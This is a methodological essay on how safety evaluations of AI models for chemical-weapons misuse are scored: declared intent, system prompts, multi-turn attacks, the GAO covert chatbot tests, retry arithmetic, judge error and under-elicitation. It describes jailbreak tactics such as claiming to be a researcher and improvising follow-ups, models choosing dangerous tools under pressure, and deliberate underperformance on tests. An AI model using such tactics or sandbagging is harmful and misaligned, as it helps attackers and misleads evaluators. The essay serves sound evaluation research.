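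Tech Against Terrorism concludes that models respond more to the purpose a user states than to the request itself. Its founder, Adam Hadley, said that a model of this kind "has not been made safe. It has been made polite." The comparison supports the first part of his statement, since a real attacker has no reason to announce his intentions and can easily claim to be a researcher. It does not explain why models behave this way. One plausible reason, which the organisation did not test, is that developers want their models to help real scientists, who ask many of the same questions as malicious users. A model has to rely on what the user tells it, which it usually cannot check.

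If declared intent has such a large effect, the wording of evaluators' direct requests also matters. Lee and colleagues' requests plainly declared harmful intent, which may partly explain why their base models scored so low. Requests for the same chemistry without the declared intent might have produced a higher baseline and made the harness's effect look smaller.

The report's headline result was that all but two of the 134 models failed. This is consistent with averages of 2% and 17% because a model apparently failed if it gave useful help with any of the 627 requests. Even a model that refused 99% of them would give useful help about six times.

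It is also unclear which models went into the averages. Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 "abliterated" models, which are openly released models that somebody has altered to remove their refusals, and all 13 failed. The two such models in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If 13 of the 134 models behaved like that, they alone would raise the overall rate for self-declared terrorists to nearly 10%, so the figure of just under 2% probably excludes them.

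In the pilot, the models fully refused in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. An evaluator who read only the first sentence of each response would have reported a refusal rate of 72%. Both tests concern terrorism in general, and their figures don't separate chemical weapons from other subjects.

### The system prompt

The system prompt can give the model an identity. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested several such prompts on a short version of SOSBench with 300 harmful prompts, 50 of them about chemistry, and compared each model's answers with and without a system prompt. Four of the system prompts were a single sentence each, telling the model that it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. A fifth, which the researchers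 call the contemplative prompt, was a 171-word text about mindfulness and care for others.

Telling a model that it was an AI agent or a philosopher hardly changed how often it answered safely. The tax accountant identity raised the share of safe answers moderately, and both the tax evader identity and the contemplative prompt raised it sharply. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the models 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The models refused many more of these with the tax evader identity, but only slightly more with the contemplative prompt. This suggests that the tax evader identity raised the share of safe answers by making the models more likely to refuse in general.

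To allow for this, the researchers average the share of harmful prompts that a model answers safely and the share of harmless prompts that it does not fully refuse. Suppose a new system prompt raises the first share from 50% to 80% and lowers the second from 95% to 65%. The average stays at 72.5%, so the model has become more cautious but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

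The tax evader result probably arises because any mention of crime makes a model more likely to refuse whatever comes next. The extra refusals of harmless questions fit this explanation but do not prove it. The same effect might account for some of the very low rate that Tech Against Terrorism found for self-declared terrorists. Testing harmless questions from the same self-declared terrorist would show how much.

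Lopez-Sola and colleagues prefer a deeper explanation, that a system prompt changes the model's "worldview", meaning its beliefs about what the world is like. They gave the models questionnaires from human psychology and found that a shift towards moral relativism correlated with an increase in safe answers (0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match). However, the same shift correlated with refusing harmless questions (0.53), so it may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and the link as correlational. Testing the idea would require changing a model's worldview while keeping its assigned role the same, which nobody has done.

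Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already answered more than 90% of the harmful prompts safely without a system prompt. They had little room to improve, and the researchers excluded them from the main comparison of identities. The other five models answered between 36% and 72% of the prompts safely. The main results combine chemistry with biology, medicine, pharmacy, physics and psychology.

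Calling a model an AI agent hardly changed its answers, so that label alone probably does not explain why GPT-5.2 became so much more compliant inside DrugAgent. This evidence is limited because a harness usually contains far longer instructions and GPT-5.2 was not one of the models in this experiment.

### Agent tasks under pressure

An agent may also do something harmful without receiving a harmful request. Scale AI's *PropensityBench* simulates this by giving the model a task and a choice of safe and dangerous tools, then putting it under the kind of pressure that might arise in real work. The benchmark covers chemical security, biosecurity, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading copies of itself). It is designed to measure what a model would do with a dangerous capability, rather than what it can do.

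PropensityBench measures which tool a model chooses, so its results cannot be compared directly with an attack success rate (ASR) or a refusal rate. A model could refuse every dangerous chemistry question and still choose the harmful tool when the safe one seems unlikely to complete the task. To attribute that choice to the pressure applied in the test, an evaluator needs a matched baseline with the same task and tools but no pressure.

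Scale AI interprets the choice of the dangerous tool as evidence of the model's underlying inclinations. A model might also choose that tool because it misunderstood what the tool does, or because it recognised that the environment was a simulation and its actions would have no real consequences.

### The length of the conversation

In a longer conversation the user can react to a refusal and try something else. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn part consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, spread over all the models. The results for seven of them, with the ASR rounded to whole numbers, were:

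| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% | +54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% | +19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% | −35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% | +9 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% | −26 |

Single-turn tests can miss differences between models that appear in multi-turn attacks. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Nova 2 Lite are almost identical on single prompts, but on multi-turn attacks Grok has the highest rate of the 15 models and Nova 2 Lite has the lowest.

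In an earlier report by the same two researchers, openly released models were between two and ten times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as to single prompts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In the newer report, multi-turn attacks were less successful than single prompts against the three Amazon Nova models, by 26 to 35 points. Attackers' ability to adapt over several turns, which some models may resist better than others, could explain the earlier result. It does not easily explain the Nova results, because extra turns alone should not make an attacker less successful.

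Nova's multi-turn rates may be lower because its safeguards are stronger on the subjects that came up in those conversations. The comparison uses the same models for single-prompt and multi-turn attacks, but apparently not the same requests. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice are prominent among the single prompts, while the multi-turn categories include murder and bomb threats. Many of the single prompts also contain a manipulation already, so they are not a baseline of direct requests. Conley and Chang call their approach "comparative rather than causal".

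The multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) is the share of individual attacks that succeed. Because conversations contain nearly five attacks on average, the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher.

Cisco sells products for testing and protecting AI systems, so it benefits if customers decide that standard benchmarks are inadequate. That is a reason to look for independent confirmation, especially since the report does not re-examine how the original graders labelled the answers. The report also gives no separate result for chemistry.

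The two Grok rows are a cleaner comparison because Conley and Chang ran the same evaluation on the same model and changed only whether it reasoned before answering. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn ASR from 88% to 43% and the single-turn ASR from 34% to 24%. Jiang and colleagues saw a change in the same direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on chemistry alone. Reasoning before replying may help a model detect where a conversation is heading, but neither study tested why it helped.

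A long conversation does not by itself seem to make a model less likely to refuse. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of the same model chat freely for 60 messages, then added the harmful SOSBench prompts at the end. Safe answers became more common in all five models that had room to improve, although the gain for GPT-4.1 nano was marginal. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused no more harmless questions than before, so most of the improvement did not come from refusing everything. Grok 4.3, however, refused about six times as many. For DeepSeek, even a conversation about arithmetic reduced the attack success rate.

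The researchers conjecture that a long and stable conversation may put the model in a more reflective state. The result still makes it less likely that the number of messages explains Cisco's increases. How the attacker uses the extra messages probably matters more.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, saw the same thing on a small scale. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, posing as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They gave two of the chatbots, chosen at random, a scenario about an explosive device and gave the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. The tests did not cover chemical weapons. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised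 follow-up messages based on the answers, and in less than 12 hours of testing each platform provided information useful for an attack.

GAO allowed itself 24 working hours per platform. An evaluation that ended with the prewritten prompts would have reported that all four chatbots refused. The difference in results cannot be attributed to conversation length alone, because the investigators also changed their wording and tactics.

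GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable after consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander. The plans also drew on outside sources and the investigators' own experience, and they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that some responses contained inaccurate maps and one proposed a date that did not match the intended event. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary web search, which GAO did not measure. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO also accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare platforms.

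OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and said that only three fell short of its current policy, but GAO considered the information from the whole exercise useful for an attack. Both could be right, because a user can assemble a plan from many answers that each look acceptable, and a judge who grades one answer at a time would not notice. OpenAI also argued that GAO had not clearly separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added. If so, the chatbot's share of the plan may have been smaller than it appears.

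Some evidence suggests that newer safeguards take more effort to defeat. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get around a model's safety rules across many requests. The institute found that the time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

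OpenAI makes a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra. It sent the newer model the requests behind the 325 responses and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, though nobody outside the company has verified this. Replaying old messages is also a weaker test than GAO's, because the investigators wrote their follow-ups in response to an older model's answers and would have written different ones to Astra.

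## How do retries and graders change the score?

All four chatbots in the GAO test refused the investigators' first prompts but gave useful information after further attempts. Every evaluator has to decide how many tries to allow, how to combine the results into one score, and who judges the answers. The combining rule and the judge can change the score a good deal even when the model's answers are the same.

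### The arithmetic of retries

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose that request i gets a harmful answer with probability p_i on each try. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p_i. If the tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p_i)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Averaging this over the n requests in the test gives the expected score:

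pass@k = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

With k = 1, this is the average success rate. Lee and colleagues' version, the mean ASR, is the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over three runs.

Retries raise the chance of success only for requests that sometimes work and sometimes fail. For example, a request that succeeds half the time has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

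The same average ASR can give very different pass@k values. With a mean ASR of 50%, pass@3 should be about 87.5% if every request succeeds half the time, but pass@3 and pass@100 are both 50% if half the requests always succeed and the other half never do. Any other mixture with the same average has an expected pass@3 between 50% and 87.5%.

Lee and colleagues sent 50 direct requests to GPT-5.2 inside DrugAgent, three times each. The mean ASR was 50.0% and pass@3 was 72%, meaning that 75 of the 150 answers were harmful and 36 of the 50 requests got at least one harmful answer. If the requests had all been equally easy, about 44 should have succeeded at least once. That gap is too large to plausibly be chance, so some requests must be much easier than others.

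The four base models show the same pattern under the fixed rewording:

| Setup | Mean ASR | Observed pass@3 | Expected pass@3 if all requests were equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, direct requests | 50.0% | 72% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2, fixed rewording | 8.0% | 16% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, fixed rewording | 14.0% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, fixed rewording | 26.7% | 36% | 61% |
| GPT-6-Luna, fixed rewording | 8.7% | 16% | 24% |

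Two more tries doubled GPT-5.2's rate under the fixed rewording but raised GPT-5.6-Luna's by only about a third. GPT-5.6-Luna tended to give harmful answers to the same requests each time.

Success rates after three tries are a poor guide to success rates after ten. A hypothetical test in which half the requests succeed 82% of the time and the other half 18% of the time has a mean ASR of 50% and a pass@3 of 72%, just like the DrugAgent result. A test in which three-quarters of the requests succeed 67% of the time and the rest never succeed has almost the same mean ASR and pass@3. After ten tries, however, the first test reaches 93% and the second only 75%. We can't tell from the results for one and three tries which test is closer to the truth.

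Measuring further is the only real solution. An evaluator who takes n answers to a request and finds that c of them are harmful can estimate the chance of success for any k up to n:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of k-answer selections that contain no harmful answer. With two harmful answers out of ten, the estimate for three tries is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Pass@k is the average of these estimates over all the requests. The three tries in Lee and colleagues' experiment seem to be the only published data of this kind for dangerous chemistry.

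### When the average and pass@3 disagree

The choice between mean ASR and pass@3 can change whether a harness appears to make a model safer or less safe. Under the fixed rewording, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Luna had a lower mean ASR inside STELLA than on its own (22.7% versus 26.7%), but a higher pass@3 rate (40% versus 36%).

Converting the percentages back into counts explains the reversal. STELLA gave fewer harmful answers than the base model (34 versus 40), but they were spread over more requests (20 versus 18).

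Neither difference is large enough to establish that STELLA changed anything. The pass@3 difference is two requests, and STELLA's mean has a standard error of 4.1 points across the three runs. Still, the mean and pass@3 point in opposite directions in six of the 60 single-turn comparisons between a harness and its base model. All six differences are small, and in each case the harness has the lower mean and the higher pass@3. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that a harness adds randomness, for example through extra calls to the model, and so spreads the harmful answers over more requests.

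The mean score reflects what a user gets by asking once, while pass@3 reflects what a user gets by asking three times and recognising a harmful answer among the three. Recognising it may be easy when the other two are refusals, but it is much harder when all three contain confident chemistry and only one is right. Pass@3 can therefore overstate the danger from someone with little knowledge of chemistry.

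The adaptive attack's rates belong to neither category. Its three graded attempts per request come from one search and are not independent, so applying the pass@k formula to them would give a meaningless result.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. Its Chemical Misuse Safeguards benchmark covers 54 models and uses single-turn and multi-turn attacks that seek help with chemical weapons. The score is the chance that an attack gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3% and Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%.

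A real attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the single-attempt scores would grow as follows:

| Model | Measured, 1 attempt | Calculated, 10 attempts | Calculated, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

The last figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%. It shows that a low score for one attempt does not guarantee safety against a hundred. It is not a forecast, because the formula assumes the attempts are independent and they are not.

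One reason is that 1.4% is an average over different requests and attacks. If 14 in every 1,000 combinations of request and attack always succeeded and the rest never did, someone who picked one combination at random and repeated it a hundred times would still have only a 1.4% chance of success. Repeating an attack unchanged a hundred times should therefore give a success rate between 1.4% and 76%, depending on how unevenly successes are spread across the combinations.

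An attacker who learns from failures could do better than 76%. GAO's first prompts failed, so a calculation based on them would have predicted no success at any number of attempts, but the investigators succeeded by changing their approach. But a provider may notice the suspicious requests from one account and close it before the attacker has made all hundred attempts.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break AI models, and in one set of results the successes were spread unevenly among participants. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, had any success, with an average of 133 breaks each. If everyone had made the average number of attempts, more than 1,200, each with an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically every participant would have succeeded at least once.

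Some of those 1,179 people were presumably more skilled, but they may also have been more persistent. Even if attempts were independent, someone who gave up after eleven would have only a 27% chance of success, so many people quickly losing interest could produce a similar result. We can't separate skill from persistence using the totals alone. The totals also count each user message as an attempt, whereas an attempt in the chemistry benchmark may be a whole conversation. The competition's 2.8% is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4%.

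iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found chemical safeguards weaken under sustained attack, but it gives no rates for this. It does give rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. The chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates can't substitute for the missing chemical rates, because resisting hidden instructions is a different problem from refusing a chemistry request.

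*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably break a model's safeguards and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This measure accounts for retries without assuming that they are independent, but it depends on the testers' skill and on what they count as reliable. The headline result also combines chemical attacks with biological and cyber attacks.

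### Uncertainty in small tests

A test of fifty requests leaves a wide range of possible success rates, even if the judge makes no mistakes. An exact 95% confidence interval contains every rate that the observed count does not rule out at the usual 5% level. The calculation treats the requests as a random sample of the ones that matter.

| Harmful answers | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
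| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45.2% to 73.6% |

The second and third rows show GPT-5.5's results under the adaptive attack, on its own and inside either CACTUS or ChemToolAgent. The two intervals are far apart, so fifty requests were enough to establish a difference, but not to estimate its size with any precision.

A model that sometimes gives harmful answers can still score zero on a small test. If the true rate were 5%, a test of fifty requests would find no harmful answers about 8% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound after 0 of 50 is 5.8%, close to the 6% given by the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of requests. Getting that bound below 1% would take 299 requests with no harmful answers.

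Asking the same fifty requests three times shows how much the model's behaviour varies between runs, but it does not provide the same information as asking 150 different ones. Lee and colleagues report the variation between runs as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the three run rates divided by √3. The largest standard error was 7.4 points, for GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent under the fixed rewording.

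The smallest standard error was 0.0, for GPT-5.5 in STELLA under direct requests, where each run had exactly two harmful answers out of fifty, a mean of 4.0%. The system's rate of harmful answers is still uncertain, because a different set of fifty requests might have given a different result. The exact confidence interval for two in fifty is 0.5% to 13.7%.

Comparing models with low rates also requires large samples. An evaluation would need about 3,500 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 1.4% and 2.3% at the 5% significance level. Gray Swan's chemistry benchmark ranks GPT-6.2 Astra above GPT-6.2 Sol, but the reliability of that ranking depends on the number and variety of attempts behind it.

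### The judge's instructions

The judge can introduce as much uncertainty as the sample. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a general safety benchmark, and one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded every answer under 12 sets of instructions.

All 12 judge prompts defined harm as specific and actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Six told the judge to examine the answer claim by claim, and the other six asked for an overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert identity. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, and the three were supposed to mean the same thing.

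DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Two versions of the same combination gave rates of 13.3% and 33.3%, which covers most of that range. The deliberate differences had smaller effects. On average across the six models, asking for an overall verdict raised the rate by about 3 percentage points, and leaving out the expert identity raised it by about 1.5.

The rewording changed how some models ranked against each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared safer than GLM-5 under one version (5.8% versus 7.9%) but less safe under another (16.8% versus 15.0%). DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, and GPT-4.1's rate never moved by more than 2.1 points. Rewording probably matters most for models that give many borderline answers, because a clear refusal leaves the judge little to interpret.

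The effect on chemistry was much smaller than the headline figure. HarmBench groups its 56 chemical and biological requests in one category, where the harmful-answer rate changed by 4.3 points, compared with 39.6 points for copyright, which makes up a quarter of all requests. Weighted by category size, copyright appears to account for roughly four-fifths of the total change. Whether a paraphrase infringes copyright is a matter of interpretation, so it isn't surprising that the wording matters there.

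Even so, 4.3 points is a lot compared with the 5.5% average rate for chemical and biological requests. Changing the judge's instructions could nearly double or halve rates this low.

Zhang also tried three judge models, each with different versions of the instructions. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of answers as harmful, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. GLM-5's higher rate may come from its instructions, which were the versions that also produced the highest rates in the first experiment. With those same versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 17%, so GLM-5 may be the more lenient of the two.

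Zhang did not have people grade the answers, so the experiment can't show which instructions were right. The true rate for DeepSeek V3 could be near either end of the range, or outside it.

### How mistakes by the judge affect the score

People did grade the answers in a study from Microsoft. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, collected 1,250 prompts and answers, and human annotators rated both for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The researchers then compared two model graders with the human ratings:

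| Grader and text | Share of harmful labels found | Share of harmful verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompts | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5, answers | 48% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, prompts | 86% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, answers | 32% | 39% |

Both graders did much worse on answers, the part a safety evaluation needs them to judge. GPT-5 gave about twice as many harmful verdicts as the annotators, and DeepSeek V3.1 gave about a sixth fewer. Both still agreed with the annotators on more than 93% of the labels for answers, because nearly all the answers were safe. High overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a grader can find the few harmful answers in a set.

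Nearly half of GPT-5's mistakes involved answers meant to educate or explain, and in many the problem was vocabulary that only sounded harmful. Chemistry answers often serve these purposes and use such vocabulary, but Hu and colleagues did not test any, so the size of the problem in chemistry is unknown.

A short formula shows what such mistakes do to a score. Let r be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. Then

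measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

If no answer is harmful, the measured rate equals the judge's false-positive rate. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 5% of the cases that annotators had marked as safe, so a judge with that error rate would produce a measured rate of about 5% for a safe model. Many of the base-model rates in chemistry are no higher than that.

Subtracting a matched baseline removes these false alarms if s and f are the same with and without the harness. The measured difference is then (s − f) times the true one, so these grading errors make a harness look less dangerous than it is. For example, a judge that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would turn a true increase of 40 points into a measured increase of 30.

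Retries raise the chance that a request produces a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, a perfectly safe model will have a pass@3 of about 3%, and after 100 tries 63% of the requests will have at least one false success. Grading mistakes also distort extrapolations from a low single-attempt rate. If half the successes in a measured rate of 1.4% were grading mistakes, the true rate would be 0.7%, and the calculated chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would fall from 76% to about 50%.

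The same answers can also yield different, equally correct harm rates, depending on how severe an answer must be to count as harmful. The annotators in the Microsoft study used four levels of severity. They found at least some harmful content in 11.3% of the answers, but only 3.7% reached the medium level and 0.6% the high level.

### Why chemistry is hard to grade

To judge whether a chemical procedure is dangerous, a grader needs to know whether it would work, whereas a grader can judge whether an insult is hateful just by reading it. A fluent, confident answer with the right vocabulary may describe a reaction that doesn't happen, or one that makes something harmless. Notation can also look right but be wrong. The requests in Lee and colleagues' experiment typically ask for SMILES, a way of writing a molecule as a line of characters, in which one wrong character can mean a different molecule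 or none at all. Ordinary chemistry software can check whether such a line describes a possible molecule, but that doesn't establish that the proposed reaction would produce it, or that the product would be more harmful.

A judge without this knowledge may count a confident but useless answer as harmful, or dismiss a short, correct one because it looks incomplete. Questions written in advance by experts, like those in FORTRESS, reduce these mistakes because the judge only has to check for particular content. They work less well when a request has many correct answers that the experts did not foresee.

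Intent also makes answers hard to grade. Scale AI built its DualChem benchmark around cases where the same answer could support either legitimate research or harmful activity (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). A judge who sees only the answer can't decide whether the model should have provided it, and two evaluators who agree completely about the chemistry could still disagree on that question.

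Expert graders would help, but they are slow. Li and colleagues' experts needed an hour and a half per answer. At that rate, one person working full-time would take about eight years to grade all 10,800 single-turn answers in the harness experiment, which explains why evaluators use model judges. An expert could more realistically check only the 75 harmful answers that GPT-5.2 gave to direct requests inside DrugAgent. This would take about three weeks and would show how much of the experiment's largest effect involves chemistry that works. An expert should also read a sample of the answers that the judges passed as harmless, because the judges may have missed some harmful ones.

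### Low attack success without refusal

A model can have a low attack success rate and still refuse less than half the time, as Lee and colleagues found. Under direct requests, averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Setup | Explicitly refused | Judged harmful | Neither (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.3% | 6.0% | 4.7% |
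| GPT-6-Luna | 46.0% | 2.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent | 8.7% | 1.3% | 90.0% |

The last column is a minimum because an answer that apologised and then complied could count as both a refusal and harmful. A keyword search detected the refusals, while the model judges detected harm.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-6-Luna have similarly low success rates for different reasons. GPT-5.2 refused nearly everything, while at least half of GPT-6-Luna's answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Inside DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna refused almost nothing, but its success rate was even lower.

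The published figures do not show what those other answers contained. Some may have had incorrect or incomplete chemistry, which a better model or better tools might correct. In others, GPT-6-Luna may have deliberately steered the user towards something safe without using any of the phrases in the keyword search. If so, the true refusal rate is higher than 46%, and a better model or better tools would not necessarily change the decision to give a harmless answer.

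Some evidence suggests that better tools alone would not be enough. None of the five harnesses raised GPT-6-Luna's pass@3 for direct requests, although several provide chemistry tools. The adaptive attack worked far more often in four of the harnesses, so the model could produce answers that the judges considered harmful.

Changes in the refusal rate are also a poor guide to changes in harm. For GPT-5.5 under the adaptive attack, CACTUS reduced refusals from 80% to 8%, and the ASR rose from 2% to 60%. For GPT-5.2 under the fixed rewording, the same harness reduced refusals from 81% to 52%, but the mean ASR also fell, from 8.0% to 0.7%. This may be because CACTUS made the answers worse, which someone could check by reading them.

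## Can a weak test setup hide what a model knows about chemistry?

About half of GPT-6-Luna's answers to direct requests were neither refusals nor harmful. The model may lack the chemistry knowledge, or the test may have failed to bring it out. Evaluators call the second case under-elicitation, where a weak test setup produces a score below the model's actual capability. A developer who mistakes under-elicitation for missing knowledge may release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

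*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers typical questions well, and possesses it if it would do so under some reasonable prompt. In the paper's example of translating French words into English, it is reasonable to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt, because the dictionary supplies the ability being tested. Under this definition, a low score can't prove that a model lacks a capability, because somebody may later find a better prompt.

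### Why a score may be too low

An evaluator can still narrow down the explanation, because each cause of a low score has a check that would reveal it:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the chemistry | The score stays low after all the checks below |
| It refuses | Count refusals separately from wrong answers, and ask harmless questions that need the same skills |
| The prompt or answer format is unclear | Reword the question several ways and read a sample of the wrong answers |
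| The notation is unfamiliar | Describe the same molecule in two notations |
| It lacks background information or tools | Supply them and run the same questions again |
| It has too little computation | Raise the length limit and the reasoning effort until the score stops rising |
| It underperforms deliberately | Fine-tune it on a few correct answers and see whether the score jumps |

Some benchmarks have one of these checks built in. Scale AI's *SciPredict*, which tests whether models can predict the results of real experiments, includes expert-written notes on the background knowledge each question requires. An evaluator can run the same question with and without the notes. If the score rises with the notes, the model could reason about the experiment but was missing some facts.

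A bad prompt affects multiple-choice tests less, and these tests also offer a simple check for deliberate underperformance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP, each with four options. Random guessing would get about 102 right, and would get fewer than 80 right less than 1% of the time. A model that scores below 80 without refusing or garbling its answers can probably identify correct options well enough to avoid them. This check would miss a model that deliberately scored about 102.

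### Wording and notation

The most detailed evidence on wording in chemistry comes from *ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models on 4,484 ordinary chemistry questions. The questions fell into eight categories, from counting rings in a molecule to predicting the product of a reaction. Most tasks had four wordings with the same meaning, which GPT-5 Pro drafted and the researchers checked by hand. Every model got the same system prompt and no worked examples.

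The largest swings came from ClinTox, a set of 148 yes-or-no questions about whether a compound failed clinical trials because it was toxic:

| Model | Accuracy, worst wording | Accuracy, best wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Falcon | 9.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 23.6% | 89.9% |

Llama 3 probably gave the same answer to every question under each wording, so the gap between its two scores is probably not a case of under-elicitation. The scores correspond to 14 and 134 correct answers, which add up to 148, the total number of questions. A model would get those scores by answering "yes" to every question under one wording and "no" to every question under the other. ChemLLM, a chemistry model, scored 90.5% under all four wordings, and DeepSeek-R1-Direct scored 9.5% under all four. Their scores also add up to 100% on each of three further yes-or-no tests, so each model seems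 to have given one fixed answer throughout.

The wording may have changed which answer Llama 3 favoured without revealing anything about its knowledge of chemistry. Even GPT-5.6-Luna's best result is slightly worse than answering "no" every time. An evaluator can avoid rewarding a fixed answer by calculating accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic compounds and averaging the two figures, because giving the same answer every time then scores 50%.

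Wording also affected tasks without a yes-or-no answer, but some much more than others. GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 75% at balancing chemical equations, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the four wordings. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy varied by only about 1 point when it converted chemical names into SMILES, the line notation for molecules. A test with only one wording could therefore have given a badly misleading score for equation balancing, although it would have been enough for the SMILES task.

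The notation used for molecules can also change a model's score. Some of the tasks presented each molecule both in SMILES and by its systematic (IUPAC) name. Kale-Chem was 27 points more accurate with names when judging whether two descriptions referred to the same molecule, while Llama 2 was 13 points more accurate with SMILES when comparing how similar molecules were. *Inconsistency of LLMs in Molecular Representations* reports that general-purpose models gave consistent predictions for the two notations at most 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own data did not eliminate the inconsistency.

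A model may therefore understand a reaction and still fail a question about it because it can't read or write the notation. GPT-5.6-Luna converted names into exactly the right SMILES only 16% of the time, compared with 78% for ChemDFM-R, a specialised chemistry model. That is a handicap in any test that requires answers in SMILES, as Lee and colleagues' requests typically do. *ChemInsight* (2026) can help detect the problem because, besides its 203 difficult questions, it has a separate set of 50 single-step questions on naming molecules, writing SMILES and predicting properties. A model that fails the difficult questions but passes the simple ones probably has trouble with the reasoning. If it fails both, the evaluator should fix the notation before drawing conclusions about the reasoning.

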